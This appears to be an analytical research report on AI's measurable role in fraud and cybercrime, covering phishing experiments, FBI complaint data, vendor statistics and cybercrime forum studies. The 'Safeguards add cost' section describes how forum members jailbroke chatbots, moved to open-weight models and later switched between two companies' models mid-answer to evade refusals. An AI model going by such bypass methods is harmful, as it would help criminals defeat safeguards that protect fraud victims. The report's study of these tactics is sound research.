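Spammers would probably still have adopted ChatGPT if model development had stopped in November 2022. Its first version could already write fluent English and reword messages, and spammers still used AI mainly for those tasks in 2025. Adoption in business email compromise also doesn't seem to have depended on better models. The AI-written share of these emails passed 10% within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, then rose about four percentage points over the next 21 months, while models improved enormously. If better models had driven adoption, the share should have grown faster in the later period.

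But both curves come from a period when models were still improving. Between 2022 and 2025 models became cheaper and better at following instructions, and good open-weight models appeared. Any of these changes could have persuaded spammers who had given up on the first ChatGPT to try again, and the March 2024 jump in spam is compatible with that. Some improvements also go beyond text. Cidon told TechRepublic, in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that cheap voice cloning would probably make impersonation attacks on businesses much more effective.

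The case for diffusion seems stronger for polished text. Voice cloning would have counted as a new capability under a freeze in 2022, but it counts as diffusion under a freeze today, since Cidon describes realistic cloning as freely available. A later freeze leaves offenders more existing capability to adopt, and by 2025 email fraudsters had made little use of what was available to them.

### Do AI-written emails get more clicks?

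Criminals' adoption of AI does harm only if it makes fraud more effective or cheaper. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested this with models from 2024, using phishing emails tailored to each target. They recruited 101 people around universities and told them to expect marketing emails. An automated tool searched the web for each target, built a profile that was accurate in 88% of cases, and wrote the email. The fully automated emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails written by human experts. AI emails written with some human help got clicks from 56%, and generic phishing emails from 12%.

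With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on 54% is around 20 percentage points, so the tie is weak evidence that AI and the experts are equally effective. The gap between 54% and 12% is too large to be chance, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of personalisation. Chen and colleagues take the same two figures from an industry source and report them as results of AI-enabled "operations" and "traditional campaigns", so it seems that a small campus experiment is now cited as data on real crime.

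Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, separated the effects of AI writing and personalisation in a much larger trial. They sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. A generic email by GPT-4o got clicks from 3.7% of recipients and a generic human one from 4.1%, so AI writing alone did not raise the click rate. Emails personalised by small open-weight models got clicks from 10.0%. A senior security researcher, who spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails, got clicks from 24.2%.

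The study's conclusion that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate overstates the effect. Personalised emails could go only to staff with public information online, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any. Staff with public information also clicked more on generic emails. Averaging the study's subgroup figures for these staff gives click rates of about 7% for the generic AI email and 5% for the human-written one. Compared with those rates, personalisation multiplies clicks by roughly 1.5 to 2. This estimate is rough, since each of these subgroups had only about 100 people.

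Other features of the trial probably lowered all the rates. The university had warned staff that phishing exercises were coming, and it trains them regularly. The researchers also avoided commercial models, partly for privacy, although ChatGPT built better profiles than their local models in a small side test. But more information about a target didn't help. Staff with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3% of the personalised emails, about half the rate of the others, and the models tended to paraphrase long profiles into text with few concrete details.

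It is hard to tell from these trials how much difference better models would make. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Heiding's group in which GPT-4's emails reached at most 44%, while emails by people trained in psychological manipulation reached 79%. The later tie at 54% suggests that models had caught up by 2024, though both experiments were small. In the German trial, the human still did 2.4 times as well as the models, but those models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. If the models of 2024 do match experts, offenders could close most of the gap between 10% and 24% by switching to a model that already exists. If they don't, closing it would require more capable models.

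The clearest gain from AI is lower cost. The German workflow took about 45 seconds and cost less than 3 cents per email, or about 30 cents per click. Working by hand, the security researcher needed nearly half an hour per click. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

Few real attackers seem to have used AI to personalise phishing emails by the time of the newest comparison. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails that drew on social media profiles with real phishing emails from September 2023 onwards. AI judges gave the real spear-phishing emails 8.6% for personalisation and the AI-written ones between 75% and 92%. These ratings don't measure how many people would click, and some of the real emails may have been written with AI help. Still, the ratings suggest that cheap personalisation could spread much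 further even if models stopped improving.

### Why losses may not follow the AI share

If the AI share of business email compromise rises from 14% to 50%, the harm formula puts the increase in attributable harm at 1.4% to 5% of the baseline when the uplift *u* is 0.1, and at 14% to 50% when *u* is 1. The uplift matters as much as the adoption rate, and it depends on what the offender would have done without AI. A spammer who has a model rewrite a generic email gains almost nothing per message if the German result holds, while one who switches from generic to personalised email might gain 50% to 100%. A fraudster who already tailors each message by hand could lose clicks by automating, and would then benefit overall only by using the saved time to attack more companies.

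It is unclear whether offenders are sending more scam messages. Grant (2026), in *AI Drives Sharp Rise in Phishing Volume*, reports that filters flagged a phishing email every 19 seconds in 2025, compared with every 42 seconds the year before. But a consumer survey by the security company F-Secure, which Help Net Security covers in *The scam economy has found its AI upgrade*, found that exposure to scam attempts was stable over the past year. These findings can both be true because the survey's headline measure is whether people meet a scam attempt at least monthly, which doesn't change if someone goes from five attempts a month to ten. People also never see the extra emails that filters stop.

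After a victim clicks, the attacker still has to capture a password, get past any second login check and move the money. Barracuda's predictions for 2027 mostly concern these later steps. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Barracuda warns of trusted-system phishing surge in 2027* that phishing kits, the ready-made packages attackers use to run such campaigns, featured in about 63% of attacks on login details in the second half of 2026, and that the company expects up to 85% in 2027. It also expects 10% to 15% of attacks to come through genuine mail servers that criminals have taken over. If the later steps are what limit fraudsters, better-written emails will add little to their income.

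Defenders can use existing models too. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, correctly classified 97.25% of 381 emails and raised no false alarms. The commercial filter at the German university caught only one of 3,949 test emails. Much of the defence that today's models make possible has not yet been deployed, so attackers and defenders would both keep improving under a freeze.

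Loss records can't yet show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Chen and colleagues cite $10.3 million in reported losses from phishing involving language models in 2025, while Cidon says business email compromise alone costs American companies billions of dollars a year. But victims can't tell when a model wrote a well-written email, so the true losses from phishing involving language models could be many times higher than reported.

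## What fraud and crime statistics show about AI

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public, started counting complaints that mention AI. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of these complaints, with losses of $893 million. They made up about 2% of all 1,008,597 complaints and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

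Losses rose by about $4.3 billion from $16.6 billion in 2024. The $893 million in AI-related losses equals about a fifth of that rise, but these complaints explain less than a fifth of it, because email fraudsters were already using AI by 2023 and some of the 2025 victims would very probably have lost money even without AI. Nobody can calculate how much AI-related losses grew, because the FBI did not record them separately before 2025.

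### How a complaint gets the AI tag

IC3 gives each complaint a single crime type, such as investment fraud, and can add tags called descriptors. A complaint qualifies for the "AI related" descriptor if the information reported refers to AI. IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and apply labels, but the definition does not require evidence that the offender used an AI model.

The FBI's examples include chatbots that hold thousands of different conversations with possible investors, and deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) in which celebrities recommend an investment. Some callers clone a relative's voice and pretend to be in distress, which cost victims over $5 million. These are the figures for the largest frauds and a few other crimes:

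| Crime type | AI-tagged complaints | Share of all complaints of that type | AI-tagged losses | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
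| Personal data breach | 1,204 | 1.8% | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | $0 | 0% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the tagged losses. The FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 tagged complaints and about $799 million in losses, which leaves out 40% of the tagged complaints and 11% of the losses.

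The average loss in an AI-tagged investment complaint was about $145,000, compared with $118,500 for all investment complaints. This difference isn't good evidence of an uplift *u* of about 0.2. In romance fraud and fake technical support, the tagged complaints had smaller losses than the average for each type of fraud, and it is hard to see why AI would make those frauds less profitable. People who lose a lot may also write longer complaints, which gives them more chances to mention AI.

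### Why the tag both undercounts and overcounts

The AI tag misses many frauds because victims seldom recognise AI writing. Only 0.5% of complaints about business email compromise carry the tag, although AI wrote at least 14% of the emails in such scams by April 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 14% covers emails that a security company caught and the 0.5% covers frauds that people reported. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most victims of AI-written emails never mention AI.

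The FBI is probably right that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, but the investment figures it cites as further evidence don't support this. Total investment losses exceeded $8 billion, of which only $632 million was AI-related. That gap would be the same if offenders had used no AI in the other cases.

Some tagged complaints may involve offenders who used no AI. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) describes frauds that invited victims to invest in fake AI trading platforms. Some of the promoters used deepfakes, but a fraudster can promise profits from a trading robot without using an AI model. If a victim repeated that promise to IC3, the complaint would contain a reference to AI. Such complaints could matter a good deal because investment fraud accounts for most of the tagged losses, but the FBI has published no estimate of how common they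 are.

Even a correct tag does not show that AI caused the loss. If using AI increases offenders' takings by a fraction *u*, AI accounts for *u*/(1 + *u*) of what they take. If it increases their takings by 10%, AI accounts for 9%, or about $81 million of the $893 million. If it doubles their takings, AI accounts for half, or about $447 million.

The undercount and the overcount can partly cancel out. IC3 recorded $3.05 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025. This total corresponds to *B*(1 + *a* × *u*), so the part attributable to AI is the total multiplied by *au*/(1 + *au*). Using AI's 14% share of the emails as a proxy for *a* gives attributable harm of about $42 million when *u* is 0.1 and $374 million when *u* is 1. The tagged losses were $30 million. If the uplift is small, the tagged losses could therefore be fairly close to the harm AI caused, even if the tag missed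 nearly all the frauds that involved AI.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for losses in which AI played some part, if few losses were wrongly tagged as involving AI. But losses that would not have happened without AI could be higher or lower than $893 million.

### Where the much higher percentages come from

The FBI tagged 16 of 3,611 ransomware complaints as involving AI. An October 2026 CBS News headline, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, gives a share about 190 times as high. However, the 84% is the share of surveyed victims who had experienced ransomware attacks in which criminals exploited AI, not the share of attacks. A company that suffered several attacks would count even if only one involved AI. If every victim had suffered three attacks, and a random 46% of attacks had involved AI, then 84%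 of victims would have experienced at least one attack involving AI.

The figure comes from the *2026 Ransomware Risk Report*, which appears to be the newest edition of Semperis' annual survey of IT and security professionals. Semperis sells protection for identity systems, the software that controls who can log in to a company's network, so it benefits when companies worry about ransomware.

Proofpoint, another seller of security products, asked a different question and got a lower number. In its survey, 65% of organisations hit by ransomware said AI had made the attack more effective (Infosecurity Magazine, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, 2026). To answer, respondents had to estimate how the attack would have gone without AI, which they could not observe. They also credited AI with more convincing phishing emails, and Sophos (2026) found that malicious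 email and phishing started half of all ransomware incidents. Anyone who counts a well-written email as AI involvement will therefore find AI in a large share of attacks, including many that would have succeeded with a clumsier email.

An earlier estimate of about 80% appeared in the subtitle of *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). Two of the four people who wrote the paper worked at MIT's business school and the other two at Safe Security, a security company. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, the school soon withdrew the paper after security experts criticized it, including Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry's first wave. Techzine reports that critics found it unclear how the researchers had established that AI was involved, and objected that the paper cited malware projects that had been inactive for years.

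IBM's figure of one in four also comes from victims. For IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM paid for the study and analysed the results. Its British announcement, *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), states instead that more than one in four organisations "reported experiencing" AI-generated attacks. The figure relies on the organisations' own judgements, and because all of them had suffered a breach, the study can't show whether AI made breaches more common.

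IBM also reports that AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than the average breach. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which ends with links to the company's security products, claims that AI-driven attacks add $1 million per breach. But the difference could come from which industries were attacked. AI-driven attacks were concentrated in financial services and energy, and the average breach in financial services, AI-enabled or not, cost $6.3 million. Comparing AI-enabled breaches with other breaches in the same industry would be a much better test.

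INTERPOL, the international police organisation, published the most misleading of these percentages. Its press release, INTERPOL (2026), states that AI is enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes across Africa. The underlying report takes the figure from a 2025 survey that asked authorities in 36 African countries how often the cybercrime cases they saw involved AI, with answers ranging from "never" to "frequently". INTERPOL added the 47% that answered "occasionally" to the 8% that answered "frequently". These percentages match 17 and 3 of the 36 countries, so the 55% is almost certainly a share of countries rather than of cybercrimes. A country that saw AI in one case in fifty could have answered "occasionally".

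Many of the respondents were also poorly placed to judge. INTERPOL found that 92% of agencies lacked the technical expertise to adopt AI tools and that only 8% of intelligence analysts had advanced knowledge of AI. The report recommends more money and training for the agencies that answered the survey. Britain's foreign ministry funded the work, and the security companies Fortinet and TrendAI supplied some of the data.

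All these surveys asked respondents directly about AI, while a complaint to IC3 is tagged as involving AI only if someone mentions it. Neither survey respondents nor complainants can see the attacker's tools, so people reporting stolen money will seldom mention AI, but security staff may well suspect it when a questionnaire asks. This difference alone could explain much of the gap between 0.4% and 84%.

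Security companies disagree widely even about quantities that are easier to observe, such as the growth in ransomware victims. OECD's *AI-Driven Cybercrime Causes 389% Surge in Ransomware Victims* (2026), an entry in an incident database, takes the 389% figure from Fortinet and attributes the rise to criminals' use of AI tools. IBM (2026) put the rise in publicly disclosed victims at roughly 12% for what seems to be the same year. Because the two companies disagree so much about the size of the rise, there is little reason to trust either one's explanation of it.

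### Losses were already rising before ChatGPT

Losses reported to IC3 were about $1 billion in 2015, $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022. ChatGPT was released too late in 2022 to have had much effect on these figures. Losses then rose to $12.5 billion in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025. They grew by an average of about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The average yearly rise in dollars was slightly larger in the later period, at $3.5 billion compared with $3.1 billion.

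One might hope to measure AI's effect by extending the old trend and attributing any excess to AI. The result depends almost entirely on which years define the trend:

| Years used for the trend | Growth per year | Projected losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2020 | 32% | $17 billion |
| 2015 to 2022 | 39% | $27 billion |
| 2020 to 2022 | 57% | $40 billion |

Actual losses exceeded the first projection by about $4 billion and fell short of the other two. The $4 billion excess is not evidence that AI caused that much fraud, just as the $19 billion shortfall against the last projection is not evidence that AI prevented that much.

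Cryptocurrency is a better-documented part of the rise. Complaints mentioning cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in losses in 2025, more than half of the total. That was about $2 billion more than the year before, which is nearly half of the total increase. Cryptocurrency lets a victim send a large sum abroad quickly, with little chance of getting it back. But the cryptocurrency tag has the same weakness as the AI tag, since it requires only "some reference" to virtual currency.

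Between 74% and 83% of AI-tagged losses also involved cryptocurrency, depending on which of two FBI tables one uses, so the AI and cryptocurrency losses can't be added together as if they had separate causes. A fraudster may need both a convincing chat to persuade the victim and a cryptocurrency account to collect the money.

The same problem arises with scam compounds, guarded sites where gangs hold trafficked people and force them to defraud strangers online. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI says that criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia commit most of it using this forced labour. Most of the work is holding long conversations with victims, which a chatbot can also do. A compound that already has captive workers may save little by automating, but it could use a model to reach victims in languages its workers don't speak. If compounds expanded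 and adopted AI in the same years, annual totals can't show how much each change contributed to losses.

Recorded losses also depend on how many victims report. According to *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report* (2026), complaints rose 17%, from 859,532 in 2024 to 1,008,597 in 2025. The average loss per complaint rose by only 7%, so about two-thirds of the extra losses came from the larger number of complaints. More people may have become victims, or more victims may have decided to report. Reporting explains less of the increase since 2020. Complaints grew by 27% between 2020 and 2025, while the average loss rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. Better reporting could produce that pattern only if people with large losses became much more willing to report them.

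Some losses may also be counted twice. Fraudsters often return to a victim and offer to recover the stolen money for a fee. IC3 received complaints about these recovery scams totaling $1.4 billion in losses, and the FBI warns that this figure may include the money originally stolen.

Comparing victims by age is a weak test of whether AI drove the rise in losses. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion in 2025, up 59% in a year, and accounted for about two-thirds of the total increase. AI-tagged complaints made up 4.5% of their losses, compared with 4.3% for everyone. If AI had driven the increase, the tagged share would probably be clearly higher among older people, since their losses grew most. But older victims may be worse at recognising a cloned voice or a generated video, which would hide the difference.

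The long rise in online fraud also affects the forecast under a freeze, because the split between diffusion and new capability held baseline harm *B* constant. If *B* kept growing at 27% a year because of cryptocurrency, scam compounds or anything else, attributable harm would double in about three years even if no more offenders adopted AI and no model improved. Attributing all growth in AI-related losses to wider adoption would then make the forecast too high.

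### What data would isolate AI's effect

The FBI could estimate *a* for written fraud far better than it does with its tag. It could ask victims to submit the messages they received, draw a random sample for each crime type and run a detector on it, as Hao and colleagues did with emails. If AI wrote 14% of the fraudulent emails behind complaints of business email compromise, a sample of about 1,200 complaints would be enough to estimate that share to within two percentage points, before allowing for the detector's errors.

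Estimating *u* is harder, but police sometimes seize computers and account books from scam compounds. If those records showed when each compound started using AI and how much it took per worker each month, researchers could compare compounds that adopted early with ones that had not yet done so. Let *g*₁ be the factor by which takings per worker grew at the adopters over some period, and *g*₀ the factor at the others. An estimate of the uplift is then

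*u* = *g*₁/*g*₀ − 1

For example, if takings per worker grew by half at compounds that adopted AI (*g*₁ = 1.5) and by a quarter at the others (*g*₀ = 1.25), *u* would be 0.2. The estimate is valid only if takings per worker would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups. Better-run compounds may adopt AI first and grow faster anyway, so researchers would want several years of records from before adoption.

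Account closures could provide a second test. When an AI company bans a fraud group, investigators who can trace the group's cryptocurrency payments could check whether its income falls and how quickly it recovers. A lasting fall would mean the model gave the group something it could not easily replace. If income did not change because the group had switched to an open-weight model, the company's model would have given it almost no advantage over the next best tool, though AI as a whole might still have helped it.

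To tell whether crime has increased or people are just reporting more of it, governments need annual surveys that began before 2022 and use the same questions and a random sample of the population each year. These surveys would include victims who never contact the FBI. They would not show whether AI was involved, but would give a more reliable total to divide among the possible causes.

Fraud and crime records can distinguish harm caused by the spread of existing models from harm that depends on new capabilities only if they show which model the offender used and when. If capabilities had stopped improving in 2024, a fraud committed in 2026 with a 2024 model could still have happened, but one that needed a 2026 model could not. AI companies can see which model an account used but seldom learn what the victims lost, while police and banks know the losses but rarely the model. They would have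 to match their records case by case. If an offender ran an open-weight model on their own computer, the only record may be on that computer.

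## How cybercrime forums have taken up AI

Police and banks seldom learn which tools an offender used, but offenders discuss their tools on cybercrime forums. Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of AI use in CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from these forums and chat channels. Up to the end of 2025, they found a lot of interest in AI but little change in how people hacked. In 2026, AI coding assistants became common on the same forums.

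### A search of 97,895 threads

Hughes and colleagues searched board names, thread titles and posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They included a whole thread if even one post matched. This gave them 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. That number is a poor measure of interest in AI because a thread about a phone model would also match.

They then sorted the threads into 122 topics using a topic model, software that groups texts with similar meanings. Eleven topics concerned AI, and these never had more than 100 threads in a month. The true number was probably much higher, because the software assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI.

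Most of the findings come from two researchers' close reading of forum threads, so they depend a good deal on the researchers' judgement. The two read 3,203 threads, of which 600 were drawn at random. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in plain language and AI writes the code. The random draws were essential because they contained common uses of AI that were missing from the model's selection. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The findings don't include an estimate of the adoption share *a*.

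Hughes and colleagues compared what they read on the forums with two imagined extremes. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents do most of the work of a criminal business, so one person can buy the equivalent of a whole gang. In "vibercrime", coding assistants save skilled people time and make it easier for beginners to start, but the business stays much the same. Through 2025 the forums were closer to vibercrime, although AI was not yet helping many beginners.

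### Where AI helped offenders

Beginners got little from AI because they could not tell when its code was wrong or explain how to fix it. Experienced programmers used chatbots instead of search engines and cheat sheets, often for their day jobs or hobbies. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware.

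Products advertised as AI for criminals attracted much more curiosity than use. People who said they had developed one of them admitted that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small free model, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT (one tricked into ignoring its safeguards) would do as well or better. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes leaked code from a more recent "hacker AI" service with more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid. The service used an open model from the French company Mistral to summarise public articles on cybersecurity, and lacked the port scanning and virus generation it advertised.

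AI was most useful in low-paid schemes that people had already automated. Forum members used it to fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising money. Others used it to make social media bots less predictable, to try to keep platforms from detecting them. In romance scams, members used AI to write messages, make pictures and clone voices. One claimed to answer victims in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, to hold live video calls with a deepfaked face. Even these schemes took a lot of human work, such as editing text and running the fake accounts.

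### Safeguards add cost

In 2023 forum members could jailbreak the main chatbots fairly easily. After late 2024 they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Many switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because no company can update the copy on a user's computer. But they found these models slower and much less capable, and running them required expensive hardware. By the second quarter of 2026 one member was recommending a jailbreak that involved extra software and switching between two companies' models in the middle of an answer.

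Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards work by adding friction, even though determined people get around them. A jailbreak that fails every week can ruin a business that needs thousands of answers a day, though it is only a nuisance to someone asking a single question. In the harm formula, friction lowers *a*, because some offenders give up, and lowers the uplift *u* for those who continue.

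The complaints probably exaggerate the effect somewhat. Someone with a working jailbreak has reason to keep it quiet, since publicity helps the company block it. Safeguards also do little about requests that look innocent, such as fixing a website or translating a letter. Access can be cheap for people who know where to buy it. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) quotes an advert offering accounts with a $250-a-month Google AI subscription for $80 each.

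This friction would last under a strict freeze, because open-weight models would stay behind closed ones. Under a catch-up freeze, it would mostly disappear once someone published an equally good open-weight model, although hardware costs would still deter some people.

### Saturation in online fraud

Website owners on the forums reported falling income from 2024, which they blamed on Google's AI summaries and on people asking chatbots instead of searching. They responded by using AI to make more pages, each of which earned less.

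A simple model shows why this need not increase the total they earn. Suppose a market pays *R* a month, shared equally among *n* websites that each cost *c* to run. People will keep adding sites until each one only just covers its costs:

*R*/*n* = *c*, so *n* = *R*/*c*

If AI halves *c*, the number of sites doubles but their total income is still *R*. The first person to use AI makes a good profit, so an estimate of *u* based on early adopters would be too high for the market as a whole. Search users are still worse off, because they have to get past twice as many junk pages.

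Romance scammers described a shortage of victims. Some said lonely people were turning to chatbots for company, and the rest had become more suspicious of automated messages. A few scammers went back to personal conversations with fewer people, for which they could charge more. One forum member bet that if 5,000 people copied a scheme built on an AI-generated "influencer", 4,995 would fail.

These explanations for disappointing income come from the offenders themselves, mostly small operators. Fraud as a whole doesn't look saturated, since losses reported to the FBI rose by about a quarter in 2025. A forecast should therefore apply a low ceiling to crowded schemes like junk websites but not to investment fraud, where the sums are much larger and nobody has shown that victims are running out.

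### Where fraudsters on Dread mention AI

Dread is a forum modelled on Reddit and hosted on the anonymity network Tor. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine of its communities, dating from February 2018 to January 2026. They started from the main fraud community, found the communities its members mentioned most, and removed marketplaces, general discussion boards and communities with little activity.

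They assigned the nine communities to six stages of fraud, then searched for 32 AI-related expressions:

| Stage | What people discuss | AI mentions | Share of posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and malware | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud, including refund scams | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 30 | 0.18% |
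| Execution | Using stolen data and false identities against banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering and cashing out | 5 | 0.04% |

AI mentions became roughly twenty times as frequent after ChatGPT's release, but 62% of them were in the hacking community. Execution and extraction together accounted for only 8 of the 1,102 mentions. The first mention in execution came 18 months after the release, and the first in extraction after 27 months.

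Sundriyal and colleagues interpret this as AI spreading first through the three early stages, where people share knowledge, and barely reaching the three later ones. The shares in the table suggest a simpler division between hacking and the other communities. People discussing forged documents mentioned AI as often, relative to their total posts and comments, as people discussing fraud methods. The execution and extraction communities are also small. At the average rate for communities outside hacking, they would have had about 24 mentions between them, so their actual total of 8 is low but not astonishing.

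The delays of 18 and 27 months before the first mentions could be due to chance, so a forecast shouldn't treat them as measured adoption lags. If three mentions fell at random over the 38 months between ChatGPT's release and the end of the data, there would be a 15% chance of waiting at least 18 months for the first. With five independent mentions, the chance of waiting at least 27 months is only about 0.2%. But all five mentions in extraction were comments, and if they came from a single thread, the chance rises to 29%.

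The study's data on users give a better reason to expect AI use to spread slowly between stages. Of the 50,761 accounts, 71.6% were active in only one stage, and far fewer were active in both execution and extraction than chance would predict. If people adopt AI by copying others, a money launderer who never talks to hackers has few chances to copy them.

### What slows adoption

The forums already offer an alternative to AI. Hughes and colleagues describe a trade in ready-made scripts, website templates and stolen data, some of it free. A beginner who wants to attack a website can rent the service, so a chatbot that writes mediocre attack code adds almost nothing. Attackers keep using old exploits to avoid extra work, and they have the same reason to use ready-made tools and services instead of writing code with a chatbot.

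Technical skill is also seldom the bottleneck. Running a criminal business mostly means keeping servers online, replacing banned accounts, dealing with customers and getting the money out. On Dread, posts about laundering drew more replies than posts about any other stage of fraud. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest this may be because each case depends on the country, the source of the money and how long the person can wait. They expect AI to appear in extraction first if it becomes widely useful in the later stages of fraud. Until then, as with email fraud, better messages will add little income if the later steps limit how much criminals can make.

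Hughes and colleagues found that people, including newcomers to hacking, join cybercrime forums partly for friendship and status, which they can't get from a chatbot. Many members disliked AI-written posts, and some looked down on anyone who relied on AI for code.

Distrust also slows criminals' adoption of AI. Dupont and colleagues read 163 threads about AI posted on 21 forums in the first seven months of 2025. Members warned one another that AI companies kept records of their conversations and worked with the police. They also suspected that criminal AI products were police traps or contained back doors for stealing from their users. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still experimental in the first half of 2025.

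Most of these obstacles would remain under a freeze, though some would weaken as people found reliable sellers and shared working methods. They are good reason to expect slow adoption in hacking, but they apply much less to scam emails, which anyone can try writing with a free chatbot in a few minutes.

### How forum evidence can mislead a forecast

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so it largely misses professional gangs and states, including the state-linked hackers who have used AI for intrusions. Dupont and colleagues partly fill this gap, because nearly half of the threads they studied came from XSS and Exploit.in, two forums for experienced criminals. They too found more experimenting than routine use. Neither dataset covers groups that never discuss their work on any forum.

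That omission could matter a great deal, because adoption in the harm formula has to be weighted by harm. Suppose professionals are 5% of offenders but do 80% of the harm, and that 60% of them use AI, compared with 10% of everyone else. Counting offenders would put *a* at 12.5%, while weighting by harm would put it at 50%. Someone who used the lower figure would underestimate the harm AI does today and overestimate how much adoption is still to come, because most of the professionals would already be using AI.

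Offenders may also keep quiet about methods that work. Hughes and colleagues reply that if such methods existed, someone would be selling them or boasting about them. That is a fair point about amateurs, but a gang that earns more by keeping a method secret has no reason to sell it. The email evidence shows that much criminal AI use can go unseen on forums. By April 2025, when Dupont and colleagues still considered criminal AI use experimental, at least half of the spam that Barracuda caught was written with AI.

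Discussion of a method can decline because the method works. Threads about generating articles with AI peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then fell steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the method had started to work and people no longer needed advice. If so, an adoption curve fitted to those threads would show use shrinking while it was growing.

Counting AI threads as AI use would also create an error in the opposite direction, because many people who talk about AI crime never commit any. It would make *a* too high and leave too little room for future growth. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) classified 121,000 opening posts from 2015 and 2016 on the forum Nulled. About 26% openly concerned crime, 41% were ambiguous and 30% were harmless, and 37.5% of the people who started threads posted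 about crime at least once. Some posts on such forums also come from undercover police and security analysts, who have to keep posting to stay credible.

Security companies' figures have the same problem. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports a claim by Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon that AI crime tools have surged on the dark web. But the tools on offer may not work. The service in the Kommersant report was advertised and had 4,000 sign-ups, yet it did almost nothing it promised. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives stronger evidence against Hughes and colleagues, who found no market for AI agents that run criminal operations. It reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool on sale that runs on stolen access to AI models, and a 67% rise in talk about AI agents. One product doesn't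 show wide use, but it suggests that a market had begun to form by October 2026.

### Late diffusion or better models?

Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. The seven extra months added about 77,000 threads, or 11,000 a month, compared with 2,600 a month before. Some of that increase may come from changes in which forums and threads they collected, so it can't be used to estimate how fast AI use grew.

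The close reading shows a clearer change from January 2026, when forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as ordinary software companies did. They mostly used it for the general programming that any online business needs. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results, and people who finished a program with AI often found that nobody would pay for it. Prices for programming work fell. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) describes Sophos research that also found members of underground forums worried about losing work to AI.

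The change also affected the researchers' conclusions. In the abstract of their peer-reviewed version, Hughes and colleagues suggested that even worrying about "the rise of the Vibercriminal" might overstate the disruption so far. In the extended version, they describe existing criminal services growing in scale and intensity, and express doubts about disruption only on the technical side of cybercrime.

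One explanation for the change is late diffusion. Interest in coding assistants was already rising on the forums in 2025, and three years is not long for a cautious group to adopt a new tool. The other is that the models improved. Anthropic released several updated Claude models around the time of the change, and mentions of Claude went from growing steadily to rising rapidly in early 2026. Given the timing, better models seem the likelier explanation, at least for coding. But coding tools also improved in the same period, and the part of the gain that came from them counts as diffusion.

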